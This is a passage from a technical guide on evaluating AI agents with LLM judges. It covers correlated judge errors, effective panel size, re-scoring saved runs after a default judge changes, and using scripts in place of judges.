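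Correlated errors also make majority votes less reliable. If three judges each had a 10% error rate and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on 2.8% of runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would be wrong on 8.8%, hardly better than a single judge, according to the model of correlated votes that Yang and colleagues use.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth:

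effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The next table applies this formula to a panel of five, using correlations from three studies:

| Kind of panel | Correlation of errors | Effective votes from five judges |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model asked repeatedly (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model asked repeatedly (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 |
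| Judges from the same family (*SynthAVE* (2026)) | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Judges from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 2.1 |

Asking the same model again therefore adds very little. When Yang and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen3 model one, three and five times on LLMBar, its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, respectively. Using judges from different model families helps more, but at a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

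Kohli's judges decided either how two sentences relate (for example, whether one follows from the other) or which of two explanations is more plausible. On three sets of these questions, the full panel of nine was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. On the first set, the judges were wrong on 9% of the questions where all nine agreed. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the judges' errors could be less correlated for agent runs with clear outcomes.

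The panel in *SynthAVE*, which checked product labels for online shops, outperformed every member, although its 21 configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. A panel can also protect a team that doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's comparison of chatbots, half of GPT-6 Luna's clear conclusions were wrong, but of the 8 that Claude Haiku 4.5 also reached, 7 were right. Haiku did far better alone, however, so its users would have lost most of their results by keeping only the conclusions that Luna also reached.

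Anand's results seem to favour panels more than Kohli's do because the two use different standards. Anand measures how similar the scores would be with other judges of the same kind, and this measure rises as judges are added. Kohli compares verdicts with human labels. If all the judges share a bias, a larger panel will reproduce it more reliably.

A team can also require every judge to agree before a run passes, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does with committees of open models that check database code. This reduces wrong passes but increases wrong failures. Suppose two judges each have a 10% error rate on both good and bad runs, with a correlation of 0.5. Together they wrongly pass 5.5% of bad runs and wrongly fail 14.5% of good ones. Requiring agreement may be sensible for an agent that makes payments, but a team that wants an accurate pass rate still has to estimate the committee's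 sensitivity and specificity from human labels.

### When the default judge changes

When a tool's default judge changes, as IBM's has, the team should re-score its saved runs with the new judge before comparing scores. Suppose version 1 of the HR agent scored 78% under the old judge, and its saved runs score 71% under the new one. If version 2 scores 74% under the new judge, it has gained 3 points, though comparing it with the original 78% would show a loss of 4. Re-scoring 200 saved runs takes 200 calls to the new judge and none to the agent. Because the old conversations stay the same, re-scoring also separates the judge's effect from that of the new simulated user in IBM's version 2.20.0.

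Fiedler points out that after changing judges, the team can measure the new judge's error rates on runs that people have already labelled, without any new labelling. This works even if the old judge is no longer available.

Zhang and Yang propose a smaller test for a team that can't re-score everything. Both judges grade the same few dozen cases, including some that are known to be sound and some with known faults. The whole test takes about 200 gradings. The team then looks for these problems, starting with the most serious:

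| Problem | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The new judge hardly distinguishes between cases | Most of its scores are the same, or sound and faulty cases score alike | Don't use it |
| The cases change order | The judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second try | Re-score the old runs or keep the old judge |
| Only the level of the scores changes | The judges put more than 10% of cases on different sides of the cut-off | Adjust the scores |

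The test was designed for graded scores. Most pass-or-fail verdicts will normally be the same, so the team should instead check how many of the known faulty runs the new judge marks as failed.

Comparing each judge with itself shows how much of a change in results is due to chance. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5 as the judge of research proposals, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, but the new version accounted for only about 12 of those 37 percentage points. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, the total was similar, at 39%, but the new version accounted for about 35 points.

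A small test can also underestimate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two disagreed about whether a case met the cut-off on 12.5% of the 48 test cases but on 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%. Adjustment helped less with the Gemma judges because the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points could not convert the old scores into the new ones.

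### When code can replace the judge

If the team knows exactly what a correct result looks like, it may not need a judge. In the nwaters test, a short script could convert every date in the reply to one format and check for the right one. It would give the same result every time, even if the default model changed. But it would also pass a reply that said nwaters was *not* off that day, so someone should read a sample of the passes.

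A team can try such a script on runs that a judge has already graded. Inspect can add a code-based score to a saved log alongside the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so those runs are a good place to look for mistakes.

Code would also have helped with the food-ordering agent. Of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed, 8 involved keeping track of things such as the cart and the quantities ordered. A script can compare the cart the agent describes with the one in the database. It can also check whether the agent placed an order before the customer confirmed it, but only if the confirmation is clear. One customer wrote "if it's all good, confirm the order" after asking for the total, and a person or a judge would still have to decide whether that counts.
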